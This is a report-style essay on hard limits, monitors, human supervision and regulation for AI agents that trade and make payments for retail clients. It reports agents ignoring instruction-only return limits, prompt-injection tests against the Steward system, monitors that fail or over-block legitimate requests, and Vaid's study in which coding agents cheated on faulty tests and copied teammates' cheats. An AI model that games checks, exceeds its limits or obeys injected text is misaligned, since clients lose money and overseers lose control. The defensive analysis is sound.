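Some of the people most open to agents may also be the worst at setting limits for them. Mills divides UK adults into four groups by their confidence in using AI and their awareness of its flaws. "Optimists" (19%) are confident and uncritical, and tend to underestimate the risks. The "over-reliant" (7%) have little confidence in their ability to use AI but trust its answers a fair amount. About a quarter of adults might therefore accept whatever limits an agent suggests.

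Permission screens don't make it easy for a client to decide how much authority to give an agent. Praissman (2026), in *Talk to Your Portfolio*, describes the screen that Interactive Brokers' clients see when they connect Claude. They can allow, always allow or block each tool, such as those that retrieve balances and orders. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists similar tools, including one that places share orders. A client can see from such a list that the agent may trade, but not how much she could lose.

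Research on phones suggests that many people won't read these screens. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it. In their online survey, just 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People may take more care with their savings than with a phone app, and screens have changed since 2012, but a firm shouldn't assume that clients understand what they have agreed to just because they clicked.

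eToro makes clients responsible for understanding the combined effect of every application they connect. That is a lot to ask of an ordinary investor. One agent might keep 60% of her money in shares while another buys shares with the rest, and each would be within its own limits.

A firm can make the choice easier by starting with strict limits and showing their effects in pounds. It could tell the saver that she might lose £24,000 if share prices halved, instead of asking her to accept a "60% equity ceiling". It could then check her understanding by asking how much money the agent can move without her approval, and to whom. If she gets this wrong, the firm should explain it again and start with perhaps £5,000, requiring her approval for every trade. After a few months, she could look back on real decisions and better judge whether to give the agent more authority.

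## Which limits should ordinary code enforce?

An agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, as several models did when they had a return target to meet. A hard limit is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the AI model, where the model can't change it. Code is good at enforcing limits written as a number or a list, such as a maximum order size, a maximum daily loss or a set of approved payees, but it can't judge whether a trade makes sense for the client.

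### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

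The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the setting that switched the old function on, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it sent out orders without stopping.

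In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff then noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on the old function there too.

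If code had stopped the router when the account reached its $2 million limit, Knight might have held less than a thousandth of the unwanted positions. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What the trading rules require

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so a customer can't loosen them to get a trade through. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls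 comply.

The European Commission's standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a kill switch, which the US rule doesn't mention. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which client each order came from, so that it can stop one faulty agent without stopping everyone's trading. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of products traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. The UK kept a version of these requirements after leaving the EU, in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

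A kill switch can't undo trades that have already happened, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system. Automatic checks before each order therefore matter more, and the kill switch is a backup for failures nobody foresaw.

These checks must count pending orders, which Knight's position limits did not. Suppose the 58-year-old saver's mandate allows at most £20,000 in any one fund. She holds £15,000 of a fund, and her agent sends two orders to buy more, for £4,000 each. Either order alone would take her to £19,000, so a check that ignored pending orders would pass both and leave her with £23,000.

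### Where a retail agent escapes the rules

Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders placed by AI. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that it covers all orders for securities on an exchange, whether a person or a computer enters them. But the rule binds only the broker with access to the exchange. A retail brokerage that sends all its orders through another broker falls outside the rule, and the other broker may set one limit for the whole brokerage instead of one for each client.

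The financial limits also exist mainly to protect the broker. If an American saver has $200,000 in cash, her agent could spend all of it on shares in one tiny company without exposing the broker to much risk. The rule doesn't cover futures contracts or bank transfers.

The EU standard binds investment firms that trade using algorithms. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), trading is algorithmic if software chooses an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. A firm also remains fully responsible for any algorithm it uses from another company.

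A private client who connects her own agent is not an investment firm, and the developer of a general-purpose assistant usually isn't one. ESMA's non-binding briefing places responsibility on the firm that executes orders from another market participant's algorithm, but it is less clear whether that covers an ordinary customer's agent. In practice, such a client depends mostly on the limits her brokerage chooses to offer.

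### One order through a layered design

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed designs for a trading agent with hard limits. The system, Steward, uses nine AI agents to trade US shares without a person approving the trades. It managed $100,000 of simulated money at live prices for 102 trading days, from April to September 2026.

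Suppose Steward's portfolio manager, one of its nine agents, proposes buying a $50 share. It has reports from four other agents that study news, company accounts, the economy and market prices. The portfolio manager states only which share to buy, what percentage of the account to put into it, how confident it is, and what would prove its reasoning wrong. It does not choose the number of shares.

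Ordinary code calculates how many shares Steward can buy. Every purchase needs a stop, a price at which the broker will automatically sell. If a share is bought at $50 with a stop at $47.50, the planned loss is at most $2.50 per share. Steward limits the planned loss on any trade to 0.5% of the account, which is $500 on a $100,000 account, so it can buy 200 shares for $10,000. Its separate cap of 20% of the account in any one share would allow 400 shares. The code uses the lower number, or the portfolio manager's requested number if that is lower still.

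A stop very close to the price could make a large purchase look safe. With a stop at $49.50, the planned loss would be 50 cents a share, and the $500 budget would allow 1,000 shares. The position cap would cut this to 400. Steward's code also widens any stop closer than the share's typical daily price range, because an ordinary day's trading could easily trigger it.

The code skips the purchase if the market price has moved more than 5% from the planned price, or if the possible gain is less than 1.2 times the possible loss. For a purchase at $50 with $2.50 at risk, the agents would need to forecast a price of at least $53.

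The order then faces a set of hard rules. Steward rejects any purchase that would:

- spend more cash than the account has;
- put more than 20% of the account into one share or 40% into one industry;
- leave less than 10% of the account uninvested;
- have no stop;
- follow a loss of 3% or more that day.

If the account already held $35,000 of technology shares, for example, the rules would block another $10,000 purchase in that industry.

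Only orders that pass the rules go to an AI reviewer, which looks for problems harder to capture in rules, such as holdings likely to fall together. The reviewer can reject or change an order but can't approve one that the rules have blocked. If it crashes or gives an unusable answer, Steward cancels the plan. During the live test, the reviewer rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 smaller edits.

An AI reviewer should be able to reduce an order's risk but never increase it. Feng and colleagues don't say that all of their reviewer's edits must reduce risk. A firm that copies the design could use code to compare each order before and after the review and discard any edit that makes the purchase larger or moves the stop further away.

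The last layer is a circuit breaker, which also runs without AI. If the account loses 3% in a day, or $3,000, the breaker cancels open purchases and sells the holdings. It checks every 30 minutes, which is reasonable for a system that buys only in the morning and leaves its stop orders with the broker. That interval is far too long for an agent that trades continuously, since the Knight disaster took 45 minutes from start to finish.

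Steward gained 5.0% in the live test, while a fund that tracks the main US share index gained 12.4%. Steward lost 0.3% over five weeks in which a fund of computer-chip companies fell 24.6%. The hard limits contributed little to this result, because the agents had already sold their chip shares in May.

A simulation on prices from 2015 to 2026, with no AI involved, is a better test of the limits. With shares picked at random, the limits reduced the median worst fall from 37% to 28%, and the annual return from 17% to 14%. A client could probably have got a similar result by keeping about a quarter of the money in cash. The limits helped more with a riskier strategy of buying recent winners, cutting the worst fall from 61% to 33%. The simulation used a list of companies from 2026, which inflates all the returns, but it can still show the difference the limits made.

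### A design that asks the client first

Steward shows how to limit an agent that acts alone. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a system for ordinary investors that requires the client to approve every order.

| | Steward | Pishehvar's application |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an order | At most 0.5% of the account at risk and 20% in one share | At most $5,000 by default, with a separate cap on each holding |
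| Daily loss | Sells the holdings at 3% | Stops trading at a set loss |
| Client's approval | Not needed | Needed for every order |
| AI reviewer | Can reject or change orders | Can only block or flag them |
| If the reviewer fails | Cancels the plan | Carries on without it |
| Tests so far | 102 days with pretend money | A broker's practice system, with no real users |

The $5,000 limit would block Steward's $10,000 purchase. Clients can easily understand it, but $5,000 is only 5% of a $100,000 account and all of a $5,000 one. An agent could also get around the limit by splitting the purchase into two orders, so the separate cap on each holding matters more. A percentage limit adjusts to the client's wealth, and a firm could still show it to her in dollars.

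Before the client approves an order, a preview shows her the proposed change, the reason for it and its effect on her tax. In one example, the system advises an investor not to sell 50 Apple shares yet, because waiting 26 days would save $257 in tax. Code can calculate that saving exactly from the dates and prices of her purchases, so the system doesn't need to rely on a language model's arithmetic.

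Code also does the AI reviewer's arithmetic. If a share's price has moved by at least 10% in ten days, or the company will report earnings within two trading days, the system must block the trade. A price move between 6% and 10% triggers a warning. The AI model looks up the price change and classifies it, but code checks the classification and overrides it if it is wrong.

The two systems respond to a failed reviewer in opposite ways. Pishehvar's application carries on, which is defensible because its other limits still apply and the client still has to approve the order. An agent that acts alone should stop buying, but it should not cancel every order, because the client could lose the protection of her existing stop orders. Steward handles this well by leaving those orders with the broker.

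### Defences against hostile input

No model reliably resists prompt injection, so a firm should assume that some attacks will succeed. It should limit what a hijacked agent can do by giving each part of the system only the permissions it needs, which security engineers call least privilege.

A financial adviser whose agent reads clients' emails and arranges withdrawals could split the work between two agents. One reads the emails and fills in a short form with the client's name and the amount she wants, but has no access to payments. The other uses the form to prepare the withdrawal and never sees the email. The form has no space for a bank account number, so if an email requests payment to a different account, the first agent has nowhere to enter the new number. The payment system uses the account already on file.

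Steward separates its agents in a similar way. Only the agents that study news and company accounts read the original text, and the portfolio manager works from their structured reports. Feng and colleagues tested this by planting hostile text in the records of ten mornings. The news agent left it out of its report in all 20 trials. When the researchers gave the text directly to the portfolio manager, it did not follow the instructions in any of 30 trials. Even if it had followed them, Steward's code would have rejected the demands to put 45% or 60% of the account into one investment.

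The test used only three hostile messages, and an attacker who knew the design might do better. Separation also does little against false news. Steward's code checks that each reported event appears in a source, but a fake headline in that source would pass. Limits on position sizes and a fixed list of funds are more useful here because they would stop an attacker from using the saver's money to push up the price of a tiny company's shares.

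For transfers, the most valuable hard limit is a list of approved payees that the agent can't edit. The client should have to add new payees herself in the bank's app. The bank should treat a change to an existing payee's account number as a new payee. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the name "Mrs Patel, plumber" and change where the money goes.

A delay adds protection in case someone tricks the client into approving a payee. The bank could hold the first large payment to that payee for 24 hours and tell her about it by text message or phone call. Email would be a poor choice if her agent manages her inbox, because a hijacked agent could delete the warning. A delay can be a serious nuisance if she is buying a house, so she should be able to arrange a payment in advance. The delay also protects her only if she reads the message, and Knight's staff failed to read theirs.

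### AI monitors and false alarms

Many attacks look like ordinary business, such as a request to approve a forged invoice for a believable amount. Lists and limits can't catch these, so some developers add AI models that monitor the agent. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks each action before the agent takes it.

FinHarness uses fixed rules to score the risk of each step from 0 to 1, based on signs such as pressure to act quickly, an invented approval code or a payment with no earlier checks. If the last five scores total more than 1, a stronger AI model judges the next action. Otherwise a cheaper model does. In one example, a fake-invoice attack scored 0.22 at every step. The total was 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, and the agent referred the case to a person.

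The main test had 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests, in areas including lending, insurance and securities. Jia and colleagues compared FinHarness with the agent's own safety instructions and with two stricter monitors that they had adapted for finance.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
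| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness stopped 25 more attacks than the instructions alone, and the agent approved only two fewer legitimate requests. The stricter monitors were safer, but only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests got through. They wrongly judged 24% and 43% of the steps in the legitimate requests unsafe, compared with 5% for FinHarness. Clients would soon give up on an agent that blocked so much, or ask the firm to turn the monitor off.

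Even with no monitor, the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests. It ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and a current one would probably do better. The researchers ran each case once and didn't test attackers who knew how FinHarness worked. In a separate set of attacks with only 24 direct injections, 25% of the injections succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 8% against a simple check by the cheaper model.

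Filters that look for suspicious wording may miss such attacks completely. Jia and colleagues also tried PromptGuard, a filter that recognises phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". It flagged none of the 311 steps it scanned in the attacks, because the attackers relied on forged documents and false claims of authority.

A 15% success rate for attacks is much too high if the monitor is the only barrier. An attacker who makes five independent attempts at that rate has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against an approved-payee list, so monitors should supplement hard limits rather than replace them.

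### Controlling changes

One careless or dishonest change to an agent can undo thorough testing. In January 2025 the SEC alleged that Two Sigma, which manages over $60 billion, had taken four years to address weaknesses that employees had noticed in its investment models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, partly over a separate whistleblower rule, and repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

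Prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma modeller with fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the indictment alleges that he tampered with the models' parameters, then made more unauthorised changes to hide the tampering. Limits on trading might not catch this, because an altered model can still place orders of a normal size, so the firm needs to control who can change the model.

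The EU standard requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change to a live trading system before it is made. The firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. The SEC found that having a second person check the eight servers could have prevented Knight's loss.

A supplier's update to the underlying AI model should also count as a change, even if the firm hasn't touched its own code. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and warns that small changes can add up to a large one. If a firm retests its agent only when an update moves the recommended allocation to stocks by more than 5 percentage points, ten updates of 2 points each could take a client from 40% to 60% in stocks without triggering a test. The firm should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not just with the previous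 version.

One good way to do this is to replay old decisions. Steward stores what its agents saw, so Feng and colleagues can give the same information to a changed version and compare the results. Every quarter, one of Steward's agents proposes improvements to the other agents' instructions. Code rejected the first proposal because it was too long. The researchers replayed 15 mornings with the proposed change, for $17, and found that it would have made no noticeable difference. They also reran each original version, because an AI model's answers vary, so some differences appear by chance.

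Steward can't use these proposals to weaken its own safeguards. It can only propose changes to instructions on a fixed list, which omits the hard rules and the AI reviewer. This is much safer than telling an agent not to edit its limits. A brokerage could likewise give agents no permission to change clients' settings. If the saver herself lowers a limit, the change should take effect immediately, but if she raises one, the brokerage could wait a day and confirm it with her, in case someone has talked her into it or taken over her account.

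### What hard limits miss

An agent can obey every limit and still give its client a bad portfolio. Suppose the saver's mandate allows up to £48,000 in share funds. She tells the agent that she needs £60,000 of her £80,000 account next spring to help her daughter buy a flat. If the agent keeps £48,000 in shares anyway, every trade will pass the code's checks, but a fall in the market could leave her short. Code could enforce a rule to keep £60,000 in cash until spring, but only if someone turned what she said into that rule.

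Firms should write as many of their suitability requirements as they can into code. A cap on fund charges, for example, would catch some of the expensive funds that look fine in a single recommendation. But an agent may go as far as the rules allow, as the GPT-6 Astra agents did when they traded coffee at the highest price the accounting rules accepted. Someone still needs to judge whether the limits and the portfolio make sense together.

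Daily limits can also miss losses that build up slowly. An account that loses 1% every trading day for a month never triggers a 3% daily circuit breaker, but it ends up about 18% smaller. A firm should therefore also limit the total loss from the account's highest value, or over a longer period such as a month.

Stops don't guarantee a price either. If Steward's $50 share falls overnight on bad news and opens at $40, the stop at $47.50 can sell only at about $40. The 200 shares lose about $2,000, four times the planned $500. The cap on position size still limits the loss, because it doesn't depend on finding a buyer at the right moment.

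Selling automatically can turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss. After stops sold shares in Steward's live test, those shares beat the main US index by an average of about 4 percentage points over the next 20 days. Holding all of them until the end of the study would have earned only about $700 more, so these sales did little lasting harm. The circuit breaker cost more in the simulation that bought recent winners, where adding it to the other limits reduced the annual return from 50% to 41%, though it also reduced the worst fall from 60% to 33%.

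That trade-off makes less sense for the saver's diversified funds than it might for someone speculating on individual shares. With £48,000 of her £80,000 account in share funds, a 5% fall in those funds would cost her £2,400, or 3% of the account. Falls that large in one day usually come during a crash, when selling everything can mean missing the recovery, and many agents selling at once could push prices down further. Her circuit breaker should stop the agent from trading and alert her and the brokerage, but leave her investments alone. An agent that has borrowed money may need to sell some holdings before the losses exceed what the client can repay, which is another reason for her mandate to ban borrowing.

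## What can a supervisor catch?

Firms also need people to supervise their agents, because hard limits can't test for suitability. A supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review some of its actions afterwards. All three methods depend on people noticing mistakes in a system that is usually right, which is difficult.

### Before, during and after the trade

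A saver has £80,000 in her account and needs £60,000 of it next spring for her daughter's flat. If her agent proposes putting £40,000 into share funds, a supervisor who must approve the order first can prevent any loss from that investment, provided he knows about her plans.

Approval works less well when harm builds up over many orders, as the overspending did in *EAIR*. A supervisor who approved those payments one at a time could easily have passed them all. A supervisor also can't refuse something the agent never proposes. If the saver's money is already in shares and the agent fails to move it out before spring, the supervisor will have no order to review.

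In live monitoring, the supervisor watches totals such as losses, order counts and position sizes across many accounts, and can stop the agent. The first bad trades have already happened by the time the totals show a problem, so the supervisor can only prevent further ones. That is enough for a fault that unfolds over days, such as an agent that keeps following a deleted strategy. For a fault like Knight Capital's, a supervisor is far too slow, so code should stop the agent and a person should decide whether to restart it.

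A supervisor who reviews completed trades can discover a loss but can't undo it unless the firm can still reverse the trade. The review can help the firm prevent more losses from the same fault and identify which clients to repay. It is also the best way to find problems that appear only across many orders, such as an AI repeatedly choosing expensive funds.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a firm has 100,000 clients and its agent takes two actions a month for each of them. Reviewing all 200,000 actions at three minutes each would take supervisors 10,000 hours a month, the work of about 62 full-time staff.

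Full review could be affordable for larger accounts. If each supervisor costs the firm £50,000 a year, it costs £31 per client per year, which is about 0.04% of the saver's £80,000 account but 3% of a £1,000 account. Full review becomes impractical if agents act much more often. At the memecoin agents' rate of about 100 decisions a day, the firm would need about 94,000 supervisors.

Most firms will therefore review only some actions. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 1,000 of the 200,000 actions are harmful and a risk score places 700 of those among the riskiest 5% of all actions.

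| Actions reviewed | Number a month | Hours | Full-time staff | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200,000 | 10,000 | 62 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A random 2% | 4,000 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 980 |
| The riskiest 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 3 | 700 | 300 |
| The riskiest 5% and a random 2% of the rest | 13,800 | 690 | 4 | 706 | 294 |

Random sampling is good at finding mistakes that an agent repeats often. If one fault affects 200 actions, a 2% sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects only ten, the chance is 18%.

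Risk ranking finds far more harmful actions per hour, but it misses those that look ordinary, such as recommending a fund that charges slightly too much. The random check in the last row finds only about six more harmful actions, but the firm can estimate from them that its ranking misses about 300. Without them, the firm might assume that the ranking catches everything.

Full review could also stop fewer harmful actions than the table implies, because a supervisor can look at a bad order and still approve it. Supervisors will probably pay more attention if they review only the riskiest 5% of actions, where 14 in 200 are harmful, compared with 1 in 200 in a full review. If they catch 60% of the harmful actions in a full review and 85% of those on the shorter list, full review stops 600 and the shorter list stops 595, with a twentieth as many actions to review.

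A sensible firm would hold the riskiest actions until a supervisor approves them, and sample the others afterwards.

### Do people correct a wrong recommendation?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a supervisor to approve a bad trade because the agent recommended it, or to miss a problem because the risk score was low.

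The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a recent experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Approval screens often make refusing harder than approving. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form, supervisors have an incentive to approve.

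Professionals probably do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found evidence of automation bias in nine of them and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did tasks from their own field, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

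A financial supervisor has an expert's training, but by his 140th order of the day, for a client he has never met, he may behave more like an online worker who wants to finish quickly. Experiments on people who supervise financial AI agents seem to be very rare, so there is no reliable figure for the share of bad trades that supervisors would stop.

There is also little direct evidence on time pressure. The closest comes from a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. During a market crash, when a supervisor's checks would matter most, a long queue could put him in that position.

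According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong answers, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. An explanation such as "This fund suits her cautious profile" sounds reassuring but gives the supervisor nothing to check. He could see the problem in seconds if the explanation were "This fund charges 0.9%, the cheapest similar one charges 0.2%, and she needs £60,000 by April."

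Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A supervisor could read the client's details, write down roughly how much the client should hold in shares, and then compare that figure with the agent's. This would take far more than three minutes, so it makes sense only for a few decisions, such as moving a pension.

### Overriding good advice

A supervisor can also refuse actions that would have helped the client. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people often stop using an automated system because of its false alarms. They could stop using the risk score in the table for the same reason, since it flags 93 harmless actions for every 7 harmful ones.

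If supervisors wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless actions among the riskiest 10,000, they block 465 harmless actions a month while stopping 595 bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If a supervisor wrongly stops the saver's agent from moving £80,000 from an account that pays 1% to one that pays 4%, a month's delay costs her £200. Wrongly approving the share purchase could cost her far more just before she needs the money.

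Supervisors who fear blame will tend to refuse too often, because a client who loses money on an approved trade may complain, while one who misses a gain rarely finds out. Overworked supervisors will tend to approve too often. A firm can check for both errors by tracking what happened after each approval and what would have happened after each refusal.

### What regulators ask for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its rule *3110. Supervision* already requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate registration, to review all transactions in the firm's securities business and document the review in writing. The wording doesn't require review before the trade. The firm may also concentrate on the riskiest areas instead of examining each transaction in detail, so the rule permits something like the ranked review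 above.

The rule is stricter about who reviews. Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work, or report to or have their pay set by the people they supervise. For letters and emails, the firm must record who reviewed what, when, and what it did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". The same principle would be good for trades.

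Rule 3110 is written for supervisors who oversee people. In January 2026, FINRA published Greg Ruppert's observations on AI agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He warns that agents may exceed the authority a user gave or meant to give, and that their many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace. They may also lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. Some brokerages had begun to explore agents that devise and execute trading strategies. The observations create no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules still apply when a firm uses AI.

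FINRA has since become more specific. In its oversight report of 7 December 2026, FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who can shut an agent down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. Taken literally, that would rule out a brokerage's own agent trading for clients, however well people supervised it. But these are suggested practices, and brokerages such as Robinhood already let clients' own agents trade.

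Hong Kong has required human review of AI investment advice since 12 November 2024, when its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on language models that took effect at once, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The circular treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* explains that firms must have a person review such output for factual accuracy, test how robust it is, and keep telling clients that they are using AI. The SFC accepted that a person can't check everything in some other activities, such as monitoring staff messages.

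The circular still applied in July 2026, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reminded firms to comply with the notification rules for high-risk uses. But agents are making it harder to review every output. An SFC survey in July and August 2026 found that 30% of 20 large financial institutions used agents in their business and another 25% were testing them (证券时报, *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅*, 2026).

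On 2 November 2026 the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes. According to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026), she suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work such as back-office tasks. Advice, portfolio decisions and trading need stricter safeguards. The SFC plans to issue principles for more autonomous agents, so Hong Kong may move from checking each answer towards supervising the whole process. That shift is probably right for an agent's research and calculations, as long as someone still checks the high-stakes actions that follow.

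### AI that supervises AI

An AI reviewer can check all 200,000 actions, most of them within seconds, and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It also doesn't get tired, as a human reviewer would. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both models have learned the same outdated tax rule, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake instead of flagging it as doubtful.

A reviewer can be much less useful if it shares the agent's false beliefs. Suppose the agent takes 200,000 actions a month and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 4,000 mistakes. A reviewer that misses one mistake in ten, regardless of type, lets 400 through. If the reviewer shares the false beliefs behind half of the mistakes, it misses all 2,000 of those and a tenth of the others, so 2,200 get through.

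Using a reviewer from another developer may help, but models from different companies can have similar faults, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did in the test by Choukhmane and colleagues. It probably helps more to give the reviewer different information, such as the tax authority's current rates and the client's own messages, instead of the agent's summary of them. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that a firm using AI for supervision consider how accurate and reliable the model is.

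AI reviewers can be very good at spotting rule violations, even when they run on the same model as the agents they review. The best evidence comes from 17 experiments on AI agents that write software, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Each agent had to write code that passed some tests, but one test was faulty and always rejected correct code. The agents were instructed not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. They could report the problem instead.

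Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But about a third of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat (59 of 172) cheated too, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

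Similarly, if one of a financial firm's agents gets round a position limit by splitting an order in two, and an automatic check passes both halves, other agents that read the firm's shared trading log might copy the trick. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen among trading agents. Models also differ in how they respond to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

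The experiments suggest some steps firms could take. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting the log helps but comes late. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

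A firm could therefore keep refused trades out of the log that other agents read, although Vaid didn't test this. People and auditors would still need a full copy.

### When approval is more than a signature

Few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026). If a policy only requires a person to approve each trade, a firm can easily comply without protecting anyone.

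The supervisor needs enough time to review each action. In eight hours without a break, he can review 160 actions at three minutes each. If the firm's records show that he approved 600 in that time, he spent an average of 48 seconds on each. The firm should cap the length of his queue and let orders lapse if nobody reviews them in time, except those that protect a client from further losses.

The supervisor also needs some information from sources other than the agent. In the saver's case, the order to buy shares looks reasonable until he sees her message about her daughter's flat. His screen should show what she said she needs, how the trade would change her whole account, and what it would cost compared with the obvious alternative.

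The supervisor needs the authority to refuse a trade or stop the agent without asking the manager whose bonus depends on the trading, and his own pay shouldn't rise with the number of trades he approves. He should also have practised stopping the agent, so that he knows which orders this cancels and which it leaves in place.

Finally, the firm should keep a record of refusals, including the reason and what happened next. To avoid making refusal harder than approval, it can let the supervisor refuse with one click and add the reason later. A low number of refusals can be a warning sign. If earlier checks suggest that about 1% of orders are harmful and a supervisor has refused three out of 10,000, he is missing nearly all of the harmful ones.

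A low number could also mean that the agent has improved, so the firm should test its supervisors directly. It could put 50 invented bad orders into their queues over a few months, with code that stops them from reaching the market. If the supervisors catch 35, their true catch rate is probably between about 57% and 83%. The firm should also add some unusual but sensible orders, because a supervisor who refuses everything would catch every bad one.

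## What should be shown before launch, and how should a launch be staged?

A firm can find many of an agent's faults before any client uses it. But no practical amount of testing can show that the agent will be safe across hundreds of thousands of actions a month, so the firm should also release it in stages and keep checking it afterwards.

### What to test

According to *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, a firm should be able to show who owns a process that uses AI, what approvals it obtained before launch and how it controls changes. It should also record how it considered customers' outcomes, including its tests. An agent that advises and trades needs at least the following.

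| Test | What the firm does | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Runs the agent on 1,000 or more varied client profiles | More unsuitable actions than the firm's limit, or any that could cost a client her home or pension |
| Equal treatment | Changes one personal trait and nothing else | A difference that the client's needs don't explain |
| Stress markets | Replays past crashes and invents new ones | Any breach of a client's limits |
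| Hostile input | Plants commands and false news wherever the agent reads | Any payment to an unapproved payee |
| Outages | Cuts off the price feed, the broker and the AI model in turn | A duplicate order, or a holding without its protective order |
| Stop control | Stops the agent while it has orders open | Any new order after the permitted delay |

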